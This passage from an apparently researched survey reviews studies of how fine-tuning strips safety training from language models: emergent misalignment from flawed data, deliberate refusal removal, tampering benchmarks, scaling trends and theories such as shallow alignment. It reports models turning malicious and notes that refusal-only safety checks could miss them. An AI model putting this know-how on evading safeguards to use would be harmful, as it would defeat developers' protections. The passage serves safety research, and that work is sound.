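A customer seems more likely to submit bad advice than insecure code as training data. Wang and colleagues wrote datasets of 6,000 questions each in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect versions of the answers. They asked the tuned models 44 questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every incorrect dataset produced misalignment, and none of the correct ones did. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a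 bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle errors, which a customer is less likely to notice, caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

Misalignment appeared even when only a quarter of the health answers were wrong, although insecure code had to make up three-quarters of the programming data before it had this effect. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on ordinary human-written data, which produced mild misalignment, but only alongside some incoherence. The more severe misalignment therefore came mainly from data with systematic mistakes.

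OpenAI's safety training made little difference to GPT-4o, since a version never trained to refuse became about as misaligned as the normal one. Safety training did offer some protection in the reinforcement learning experiment. When the team rewarded o3-mini for inaccurate answers, it became misaligned, but a version without safety training became substantially more so. The experiment also qualifies Cho and colleagues' encouraging result, because a bad grader can spread misbehaviour even when the customer supplies no bad answers to copy.

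### Persona features and repair

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. This second network breaks the model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognizable ideas. They compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen the most, and then strengthened or weakened each one to see how the model's behaviour changed.

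Ten features had the strongest control over misalignment. The most powerful responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. This suggests that pretraining leaves a model able to imitate many characters, and that bad characters are more likely to write insecure code or dangerous medical advice. Training on such answers would strengthen a bad character, so the model would also adopt the rest of that character's behaviour.

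*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature raised misalignment in normal models to as much as 62%. A search of a million web documents for text that activated the features repeatedly turned up stories about villains and domination.

The feature may be useful as a warning. When only 5% of the examples in Wang and colleagues' mixed datasets were bad, it became more active even though the model still scored zero for misalignment. Repair also took surprisingly little training. For the GPT-4o that had trained on insecure code, 35 further steps on secure code, with four examples in each, reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, although some bad behaviour still appeared on a broader set of tests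 after 180 steps.

### Replications and criticisms

Other teams have reproduced emergent misalignment many times, but its size varies widely. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues (2025) reached 40% misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter model that gave coherent answers 99% of the time, so incoherence does not explain the effect. According to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), Turner and colleagues also found that, among Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, insecure code had the effect only in versions specialized for programming. Diluting the data can also suppress it. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of each training set was ordinary chat, and only one of six models showed significant misalignment, at 18%.

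*Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that training on harmless but unusual preferences produced misaligned answers 5.9% of the time for a dataset about aesthetic tastes and 4.5% for one about scatological tastes. An earlier study had reported 4.0% after training on insecure code. Rates this low may result more from the disruption any odd dataset causes than from the model learning malice. However, they are hard to reconcile with the 20% rate in GPT-4o or with the near-total absence of misalignment after training on correct advice.

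The repair result may also be less reliable than it appears. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to fix the model, and further training on risky advice didn't undo the repair. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the team matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. They did not test GPT-4o, so Wang and colleagues' repair may still hold, but it needs to be tested with matched lengths too.

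Part of the disagreement comes from the usual test, which asks a model a few dozen questions or fewer and has another model grade the answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect varies across questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which answers will go wrong. The choice of questions in a short test can therefore make the same model look much better or worse.

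Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They used it on eight open-weight models fine-tuned on 13 flawed datasets, and excluded items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment. This is good evidence that the effect is real, although the team trained each model only once per dataset. They also found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways.

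Rao and colleagues found by accident that their misaligned models showed no strong change on a standard set of harmful requests, even though the same models gave harmful answers to innocent questions. This may be the most practical finding for a vendor, because a safety check that consists only of harmful requests could pass such a model. The customer, who never meant to change the model's behaviour, would then have little reason to look further.

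## Whether stronger models are harder to change

When Pelrine and colleagues tested GPT-4, they expected it to be, if anything, harder to attack than other models, because it was among the most capable and best aligned of its time.

Stronger models could plausibly be harder to change. A vendor has the most to lose from misuse of its best model, so it will probably put more safety training into that model and guard it more closely. OpenAI, for example, let Pelrine and colleagues train GPT-3.5 on the openly harmful datasets that its filter rejected for GPT-4. A more capable model may also better understand the purpose of the rules. If it has learned a general idea of harm rather than just a set of phrases to refuse, a few contrary examples might do less damage.

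Research on hostile prompts lends some support to the idea that stronger models are harder to change. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) describes an attack on a film-review task that typically succeeded almost every time against a model with 7.6 million parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), but less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion. Larger Qwen2.5 chat models were also better at resisting attempts to extract harmful answers. But fine-tuning changes a model's weights and prompting does not, so resistance to hostile prompts may be weak evidence of resistance to fine-tuning.

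The opposing argument is that stronger models are better learners. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2020 finding by Kaplan and colleagues that larger models need less text to reach a given loss. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports a similar pattern for reinforcement learning on mathematics in models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, although the gains shrank beyond 32 billion. Fine-tuning uses the same loss for harmful and harmless examples, so a model that needs fewer examples to learn a company's ticket labels may also need fewer harmful examples to learn to comply with harmful requests.

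Both arguments could be right. More safety training might make refusals harder to remove while faster learning lets fine-tuning remove them sooner. Finding out which effect is larger takes experiments.

### What the GPT-4 result settles

Zhan and colleagues showed that someone could deliberately remove the RLHF protections from GPT-4, the strongest model of 2023, by fine-tuning it. But their experiment could not show whether GPT-4 was harder to change than GPT-3.5, because it had no harmfulness rate for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5.

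Pelrine and colleagues did publish matched rates, for harmless training data. The fine-tuned GPT-4 had a lower harmfulness rate than the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on every dataset, which looks like better resistance. However, the original GPT-3.5 already fulfilled 63.7% of the requests as the team worded them, compared with 0.8% for the original GPT-4, so it had far fewer refusals left to lose. One way to allow for this is to divide the rise in the harmfulness rate $h$ by the largest rise that was possible:

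$$\frac{h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}}}{1 - h_{\text{before}}}.$$

After training on 1,000 Alpaca instructions, GPT-3.5's rate rose to 87.1%, which is 64% of the possible rise, while GPT-4's rose to only 1.3%, less than 1% of the possible rise. After training on the set of 100 harmless examples, GPT-4's rate rose by 71% of the possible amount and GPT-3.5's by only 41%. Which model looks more fragile therefore depends on the training data, and two models are too few to show a trend.

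### Larger models learn faster from the same data

Earlier evidence on size was limited. One team had trained three sizes of a single model on corrupted data and got opposite results in its two experiments. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of size more thoroughly by fine-tuning 24 open-weight models from eight series, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. All had been through safety training.

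Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0% to 2% (at most 100) were harmful. Every model trained for five passes with the same settings. After each pass, the team gave the model 50 harmful requests and had GPT-4o mini score the answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which gives high scores to answers that comply and are specific and convincing. The main measure, the "learned" score, was the score after training minus the score before.

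The team then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

$$\text{learned score} = \alpha_s + \gamma_p + \beta \log N.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $\alpha_s$ is a constant for each series, and $\gamma_p$ is a constant for each share of harmful data. Because each series has its own constant, $\beta$ reflects differences between larger and smaller models from the same series, which controls for some of the differences between developers. A positive $\beta$ means that larger models learned more harmful behaviour from the same data.

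The estimate of $\beta$ was 0.037 after one pass and 0.063 after five, both statistically significant. If the logarithm is natural, 0.063 means that a model ten times larger gained about 0.15 more on the 0-to-1 scale. That difference is noticeable but much smaller than the gap between a model that refuses and one that complies.

The researchers repeated the experiment with two other kinds of bad data. Larger models also picked up a political slant faster, although the effect became significant only after the fourth pass. The trend was the same for code with a hidden security flaw, but it could have been due to chance.

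In Google's Gemma 2 series, larger models learned less harmful behaviour than smaller ones, the reverse of the general trend. The team noticed this only after seeing the results, so they corrected for having singled out the most unusual series. They still put the probability of a reversed trend at 96% after five training passes on the harmful answers. One possible cause is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Another is that the smallest Gemma 2 was unusually easy to change, which would make the larger ones look more resistant by comparison. Either way, the general trend does not necessarily hold for every developer's models.

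There are two further reasons for caution. First, the learned score is a difference, so a model that refuses almost everything at the start has more room to rise. If larger models begin with better refusals, some of the trend would appear even if every model ended up equally harmful. Second, StrongREJECT gives higher scores for good writing as well as for compliance. A larger model could score higher because its harmful answers are more detailed, even if it is no more willing to give them.

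### Searching for each model's worst case

A learning rate that suits a small model may be a poor choice for a large one. Instead of using the same settings for every model, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, searched for the settings that did the most damage to each. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. Eight were forms of fine-tuning, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth changed the model's internal activity while it ran. For each pairing of model and method, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score.

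They also counted a run only if the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, fell by no more than 10% of its original value. Without that limit, the search can choose a badly damaged model. Under one method, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B had dropped from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

Even with the limit, at least one method pushed every model's score above 0.74. The ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. These are final scores, not increases, so a high score doesn't always mean a large loss of protection. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which reached 0.90, had scored 0.64 before any tampering.

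The team then ran a smaller search on two bigger models, using 64 harmful examples for the main method.

| Model series and method | Score of the 8B model | Score of the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, main method | 0.81 | 0.86 (32B) |
| Qwen3, second method | 0.89 | 0.88 (32B) |
| Llama 3 Instruct, main method | 0.83 | 0.93 (70B) |

Size did not protect these models. The results also don't clearly show that the larger models were easier to change, because two of the three gaps are small and scores this close to the top of the scale cannot differ much.

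The results of TamperBench and the study by Bowen and colleagues are compatible because they measure different things. Bowen and colleagues gave every model the same training and measured how much harmful behaviour it learned. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues measured how harmful a model could become once an attacker had found settings that worked. Larger models may become harmful with less data or fewer passes over it, while smaller ones may become roughly as harmful with more training. This difference hardly matters to a determined attacker who has the weights. It matters more on a hosted service, where a vendor might catch a large harmful dataset but miss a small one.

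### Models trained to resist

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to withstand tampering. Four of them gave little or no protection against malicious fine-tuning. The exception was TAR, whose training includes simulated attempts to remove the protections. After malicious tampering, it refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the ordinary model. Its worst score was 0.12 lower than the ordinary model's.

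TAR also made the model much less capable. Before any tampering, it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the ordinary model scored about 45%. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but it still scored only 24% with a more forgiving grader. A company would struggle to sell a model that had lost so much ability.

Another defended model, CRL, showed no added resistance to malicious training, but it did better than the undefended model after training on harmless data, with an average score of 0.26 compared with 0.35. So a defence that fails against a determined attacker might still help a customer who doesn't intend to remove the model's protections.

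Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models, and none withstood every attack without reducing the model's abilities. They then tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After some adjustment, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under full-strength fine-tuning, every model with Booster or a version of TAR still scored at least 0.82. A vendor controls how long a customer's training runs and can screen the data, so the weaker attack may be closer to what a hosted model would face.

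### A comparison without a steady trend

A third study, *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, July 2026), covered a much wider range of sizes, comparing 24 open-weight models with between 0.6 billion and about a trillion parameters. The researchers weakened the models' refusals by a method other than fine-tuning, so their results are only indirect evidence of what fine-tuning on a customer's data would do.

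The drop in refusal rate had no steady relation to model size. The rate fell by 22.8 percentage points in Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, and not at all in Mistral-Large, which has 123 billion. The difference was even larger between two adjacent sizes in the Qwen3 series, where the rate fell by 38.9 points in Qwen3-8B but by only 1.4 in Qwen3-14B.

The kind of safety training predicted the outcome better than size did. Models trained with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers, lost the most, with a median drop of about 30 points. The paper reports drops of 5 to 8 points for models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. But it also lists Qwen3-8B, one of the most affected models in the study, as a GRPO model. And Alibaba developed every GRPO model, so the apparent benefit could come from something else Alibaba does differently.

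Hadetskyi and colleagues wanted to weaken refusals about cybersecurity while leaving others in place. They note that other tools can strip the refusals from models that withstood their method, including Mistral-Large. A model may have seemed "resistant" in this test only because its refusals on different subjects were hard to separate.

### Four differences that overlap

A "stronger" model may be larger or more capable, and the strongest models usually also have more safety training and tighter external safeguards. Most comparisons vary several of these factors at once, and each could affect the result differently.

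Size and ability are the easiest to confuse, because researchers often use the number of parameters as a stand-in for strength. TamperBench shows how this can mislead. After malicious tampering, the pretrained versions of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B refused at nearly the same rate, 12% and 10%. The small model still had a lower average score, 0.76 compared with 0.84, mostly because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing. That lower score could be mistaken for greater resistance to tampering. Bowen and colleagues used the same scoring method, so the same effect could account for part of their trend. They suggest checking whether larger models' advantage in learning is any greater for harmful behaviour than for harmless behaviour. If it isn't, the larger models' refusals are no more fragile, and the models simply learn everything faster.

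The amount of safety training is harder to study, since developers publish little about it. TamperBench offers a rough comparison between models that went through the later stages of training and versions that were only pretrained. After malicious tampering, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 10% of harmful requests, the same share as its pretrained version. The fully trained Qwen3-4B refused 15%, compared with 9% for its pretrained version, but the gap was only one percentage point for the 8-billion-parameter model. Whatever safety training these models had made little difference to how often they refused harmful requests after tampering.

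More safety training could even be associated with a larger loss of alignment after fine-tuning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes models from four families, with between 4 and 671 billion parameters, after training on insecure code. Models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more, with a correlation of −0.60, and the relation held after adjusting for size. Part of this is probably because a model that starts with a higher score has more room to drop. According to the paper, the pattern may also reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. The result concerns emergent misalignment rather than refusals. Still, it does not support the idea that well-aligned models are harder to change.

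External safeguards can make a model's weights look more resistant to fine-tuning than they are. Bowen and colleagues tried to train GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on their harmful datasets through OpenAI's service. Every job failed OpenAI's check on the finished model, so no customer could have used the results. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had no such check at the time, and their tuned versions were moderately harmful. The check blocked the newer models because it detected harmful behaviour, which suggests that the training had worked on them too. In a further run that the checks did not stop, GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 94% to 4%.

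None of these studies varies one factor while holding the other three constant. Together they provide good evidence that size and ability alone do not protect a model, and weaker evidence that larger models lose their RLHF protections faster. They provide much less evidence about the effects of far more safety training.

### From open-weight models to the hosted models of late 2026

Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models, because researchers can train them freely and know their size. Evidence from the best hosted models of late 2026 would be more useful, but OpenAI did not extend supervised fine-tuning beyond the GPT-4.1 family, and vendors seldom disclose their models' sizes.

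Several teams have studied emergent misalignment by training hosted and open-weight models on the same data, and their experiments give some reason to think that results carry over between the two. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code lowered alignment scores in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, with 235 billion and 397 billion parameters. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1, when tuned on a mix of insecure code and good examples, misbehaved more under a coding-related system prompt, and that the problem grew with the share of insecure code. Betley and colleagues (2026) found that emergent misalignment was stronger in larger and more capable models, and in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o.

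Models that a company hosts and models with published weights seem to change in the same direction under this kind of training, which is unsurprising because both are neural networks trained in broadly similar ways. But the size of the effect may differ between them, and refusals may behave differently.

TamperBench also tested no model larger than 70 billion parameters. According to the news site Forkast, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. That is 40 times as many, although Kimi K3 uses only some of them for each token. Extending a trend from 70 billion parameters to that size is a guess, particularly as the learning advantage of larger models appears to level off.

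Safety training has also changed. The Llama models in these studies learned mostly to refuse, while OpenAI's models since GPT-5 have learned to limit what an answer contains. Early evidence also suggests that size can help a defence. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. Restoring it took 3 times as much fine-tuning as after data filtering alone in a model with 113 million parameters, and 20 times as much in one with a billion. A future hosted model could therefore be harder to change than a smaller one if its developer built in this kind of defence during pretraining.

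A hosted service also gives the vendor controls beyond the training itself. TamperBench's attacker could try 40 combinations of settings in private, whereas a vendor's customer would have to submit 40 jobs, each of which the vendor could inspect. Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a hosted model can also restrict or withdraw it, while nobody can recall an open-weight model. TamperBench's scores are therefore best read as what an attacker could achieve with direct access to the weights, and a vendor's customers would often achieve less.

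### More ability behind the refusals

Even if all models were equally easy to change, the consequences would differ. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how much dangerous ability refusals blocked in Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion.

No public test contains realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and publishing one would itself be risky. The team therefore multiplied two simpler measures:

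$$\text{effective dangerous ability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}.$$

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on multiple-choice questions about background knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model fulfils. A model scores zero overall if it always refuses or has none of this knowledge.

Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% in the smallest Llama model to about 85% in the largest, and removing the refusals barely changed these scores. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests. Removing the refusals raised compliance to as much as 95%. If both models complied at that rate, their effective dangerous ability would be about 0.52 for the smallest and 0.81 for the largest.

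Those two figures understate the difference, because random guessing on four-option questions gives 25%. The smallest model scored 30 points above chance and the largest 60, so by that measure the largest knew about twice as much. However, the questions themselves are harmless, and a model that answers them well may still be poor at guiding someone through a dangerous project. Dombrowski and colleagues accept that their measure could therefore overestimate the danger.

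With the refusals in place, the measure stayed roughly flat as the models grew, because most of them refused nearly everything regardless of what they knew. A developer that tested only the finished model would see about the same low risk at every size, even though fine-tuning could release more ability in larger models. Fine-tuning typically lowered the models' accuracy on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, but this loss shrank with size, so the largest models also kept more of their general usefulness after losing their refusals.

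## Why a little training can undo safety training

Safety training typically uses more than 100,000 examples, according to *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025). Yet fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to undo most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, and fine-tuning on ordinary customer data can weaken refusals by accident. Researchers have three main explanations: safety training changes only the start of an answer, fine-tuning makes a model forget whatever the new data leave out, or models drift back towards their pretrained state. A related theory concerns how much safety a vendor must give up to let customers improve a model.

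### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which they call shallow alignment. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96% of their 330 harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. The base model, which has had only pretraining, fulfilled 68.6% of the requests. When the team made the base model's answers begin with a refusal phrase, that rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. In ordinary text, a refusal is seldom followed by the thing refused, so pretraining already teaches a model to continue a refusal once it has begun. Safety training can therefore succeed by changing only the opening.

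To find out whether it does, the team compared chat models with their base versions word by word. They took a harmful request $x$ and a fixed harmful answer $y$, gave both models the first $k-1$ tokens of the answer, and compared the probabilities for the next one:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}.$$

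The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. This is the same KL divergence as in the RLHF objective, but for a single position. Suppose there are only two possible openings, and the aligned model refuses with probability 98% and the base model with 5%. Then $D_1$ is about 2.8. If the two models later assign probabilities of 90% and 92% to the same next word, the divergence there is only about 0.003. In both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the measured divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

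RLHF trains a model to do little more than open with a refusal. The reward model scores answers written by the chat model, and once the chat model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful continuation to penalize. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about supervised training and direct preference optimization. If the base model already gives each later word of a refusal a probability above $1-\epsilon$, those words contribute a gradient (the signal used to adjust the weights) of less than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ is a constant. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is $0.14C$. But the probabilities Lyu and colleagues measured in Llama models were around 0.5, and with $\epsilon = 0.5$ the bound is $C$, which is no reduction. They accept that the measurements support only a looser version of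 their assumption.

### A shift at one position

The log-odds of an event with probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Models compute their probabilities from scores on this kind of scale, so it is a natural measure of how far training has to move them. Cutting the chance of opening with a refusal from 98% to 5% takes a shift of

$$\ln\frac{0.98}{0.02} - \ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 3.89 + 2.94 \approx 6.8.$$

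Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time after opening with a refusal and 90% of the time after opening with compliance. If fine-tuning reduces the share of refusal openings from 98% to 5%, the overall rate of harmful answers rises from about 3% ($0.98 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.90$) to about 86% ($0.05 \times 0.01 + 0.95 \times 0.90$). The model's knowledge and its rate of harmful answers after each type of opening stay the same.

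Fine-tuning on compliant answers also pushes hardest on the first few words of the answer. For a target word with probability $p$, the loss pushes its log-odds up with a strength of $1-p$, which is 0.98 for a compliant opening the model gives a 2% chance, but only 0.10 for a later word it already gives 90%. Qi, Panda and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The gradients were largest at the first few tokens, and the harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

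In the invented example, a model that returned to refusing 95% of the time after a compliant opening would have a harmfulness rate of about 5% after the same shift. The team trained a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat to do this. Harmful fine-tuning still raised its harmfulness rate to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the ordinary model. Deeper protection helped, but harmful examples train every position in an answer, so they can weaken protection at any of them.

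Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, though the reason is less obvious. Qi, Panda and colleagues suggest that this happens because chat models also learn stock openings for ordinary requests, such as a cheerful promise to help. A customer's examples usually start with the answer instead, which produces large gradients at the first few tokens, and the resulting changes also affect refusals. When the team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize conversations, its harmfulness rate reached 22.1% after ten updates and only 25.5% after more than 600.

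Starting with smaller updates, a common practice called warm-up, cut the harmfulness rate after the summarizing task from 23.4% to 3.8%. With openly harmful training examples, the rate was 89% with or without warm-up. Against another kind of deliberate removal, whose data contained nothing openly harmful, warm-up only lowered the rate from 79.5% to 44.8%. The drop on the summarizing task is good evidence that large early updates cause much of the unintended loss of safety in this model. But Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, whose refusals were just as formulaic, barely became less safe after training on harmless data without warm-up, with its rate rising from 1.8% to at most 2.9% across three tasks. The team trained it at a quarter of Llama's learning rate, which may explain the difference. So shallow protections don't always break, and the training settings matter as much here as they did in Kim and colleagues'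 experiments.

The depth of the protections also depends on how the developer trains them. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting the safety data in stages suppressed harmful words about three times as strongly as standard direct preference optimization, with averages of 9.0 and 3.3 on the paper's scale between the 20th and 100th tokens. A model may also detect harm without acting on it, so "shallow alignment" describes its behavior more accurately than its ability to recognize harm. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), the internal signal separating harmful answers from harmless ones grew clearer further into the answer, although it was clear only at certain inserted tokens.

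### Forgetting

A neural network that learns a new task often gets worse at an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The standard fine-tuning loss has no term for refusals, which explains why training doesn't protect them, but not what weakens them. For one small update with learning rate $\eta$, the change in the loss on safety data is roughly

$$\Delta L_{\text{safety}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{safety}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{task}}.$$

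Each gradient gives the direction in which changing the weights most affects its loss. If the two directions are perpendicular, their dot product is zero and the update does not harm safety. Safety gets worse only if improving performance on the task moves the weights in a direction that also matters for refusals. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that safety can get worse even when the first updates avoid such directions, because the curvature of the task loss gradually bends the path of training towards them.

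There is good evidence that models often retain what they appear to forget. Zheng and colleagues repeated one of the 2023 deliberate-removal experiments, in which ten examples cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety score from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals then brought the score back to about 99%. A model that had learned to decline everything would also score 99% on this test, so the result is only suggestive. Their experiment with invented biographies gives clearer evidence. They trained a small model to answer questions about 100,000 fictional people, then trained it on a new task about 20,000 others. Its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 updates. After the new task, retraining on half of the old questions restored accuracy on the other half to 96%. The model can't have learned those answers from the retraining, so it must have kept them.

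Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) report in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that fine-tuning on new facts can shift a model's internal states for all the old facts in the same direction. This hides the old facts but preserves the differences between them, so recall can return. In some runs, recall of old facts collapsed, partly recovered as training on new facts continued, and then slowly and permanently declined. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw harmfulness rise and fall similarly during ordinary fine-tuning. But Palit's team tested facts, not refusals, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

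If safety training fades because the customer's data contain no refusals, adding some of the old safety data should prevent the loss. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), a safety-trained Llama-2-7B fulfilled 66.0% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning on school maths, but less than 2% with either of two methods that reuse old safety data. This fits the forgetting account well. But when Qi, Panda and colleagues trained the chat version of the same model on the same maths problems, it fulfilled only 3.3%. The customer's data lacked refusals in both cases, so their absence can't explain why one rate was 20 times the other.

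Forgetting also doesn't explain why refusals disappear before other abilities. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 lost nearly all its refusals while its general knowledge score fell by less than one point. Fine-tuning can damage other abilities too. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), training on medical questions cut a Qwen3 model's accuracy on school maths by 32.5 percentage points.

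### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that further training weakens safety behaviour before pretrained behaviour because pretraining uses vastly more text than safety training. They call a model elastic if a little further training takes it most of the way back to its pretrained behaviour.

One explanation is based on viewing a language model as a program for compressing text. A word with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode, which is the training loss on that word measured in bits. Training a model to predict text is therefore equivalent to looking for a short code for that text. If a model with limited capacity has to compress several datasets at once, it achieves the shortest total length by fitting the largest dataset best, because a small reduction in bits per word adds up over far more text.

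Their theorem considers a large dataset $\mathcal{D}_1$ (pretraining), a smaller one $\mathcal{D}_2$ (safety training) and a very small one $\mathcal{D}_3$ (fine-tuning). Write $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ for normalized measures of how badly the model compresses the first two, $k$ for $|\mathcal{D}_1|/|\mathcal{D}_2|$ and $l$ for $|\mathcal{D}_3|/|\mathcal{D}_2|$. As fine-tuning data are added,

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),$$

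where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, the fit to the safety data worsens on the order of 10,000 times as fast.

The proof assumes that the datasets are independent and that the probabilities of different texts follow a Pareto distribution (a few very common items and many rare ones) with the same parameters in each dataset. Ji and colleagues name the choice of distribution as the main theoretical limitation. A more serious problem is that the model in the theorem compresses all three datasets together. In practice, a customer's fine-tuning comes last and doesn't include the pretraining text, so the loss doesn't penalize the model for moving away from that text. The theorem describes a compromise between the datasets, but it doesn't show that training on the last one alone produces that compromise.

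More direct evidence comes from experiments that trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer but lost that safety faster, and the decline slowed as they approached their pretrained behaviour. Another test compared how hard it was to train a model forwards to a later stage of fine-tuning and backwards to an earlier one. Training backwards always gave the lower loss, but the difference was sometimes very small. In one comparison for Llama-2-13B on safety data, the losses were 0.2320 backwards and 0.2327 forwards.

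Ji and colleagues also say that elasticity increases with model size, though the theorem doesn't establish this. Their evidence is that, among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones deteriorated faster at first and more slowly later. A run with a 72-billion-parameter model showed only that the effect exists at that size. The trend agrees with Bowen and colleagues' finding that larger models usually learn harmful behaviour faster, but faster learning in general could explain both results, even if the models have no tendency to revert to their pretrained behaviour.

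Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that the effect also occurs in reverse, with models that had learned bad behaviour returning to normal after a few updates on good data. Safety-trained models returned towards their earlier behaviour faster when the safety data were narrow, for example when every refusal followed one template. They also did so when the later training used the harmless Alpaca instructions, but this was not a neutral test, because the team had used Alpaca to train the earlier behaviour into all its models before the safety training.

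Huang and colleagues also found that, among models that had returned to the same score, those with more of the original training relearned it faster, which elasticity does not explain. Some trace of the earlier training had survived, as in Zheng and colleagues' recovery experiments. Huang and colleagues used only supervised training, on models with at most 8 billion parameters.

### What the trade-off theory proves

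In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) examine what a vendor can guarantee if it tries to protect safety during fine-tuning. They define the safety gap $G_s$ as the model's loss on the original safety data minus the lowest loss possible. The capability gap $G_f$ is the same quantity for the customer's task, and smaller is better for both.

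One strategy is to keep the loss on safety data low. The vendor may no longer have the original data, so it uses a substitute set and minimizes

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{substitute}}(\theta),$$

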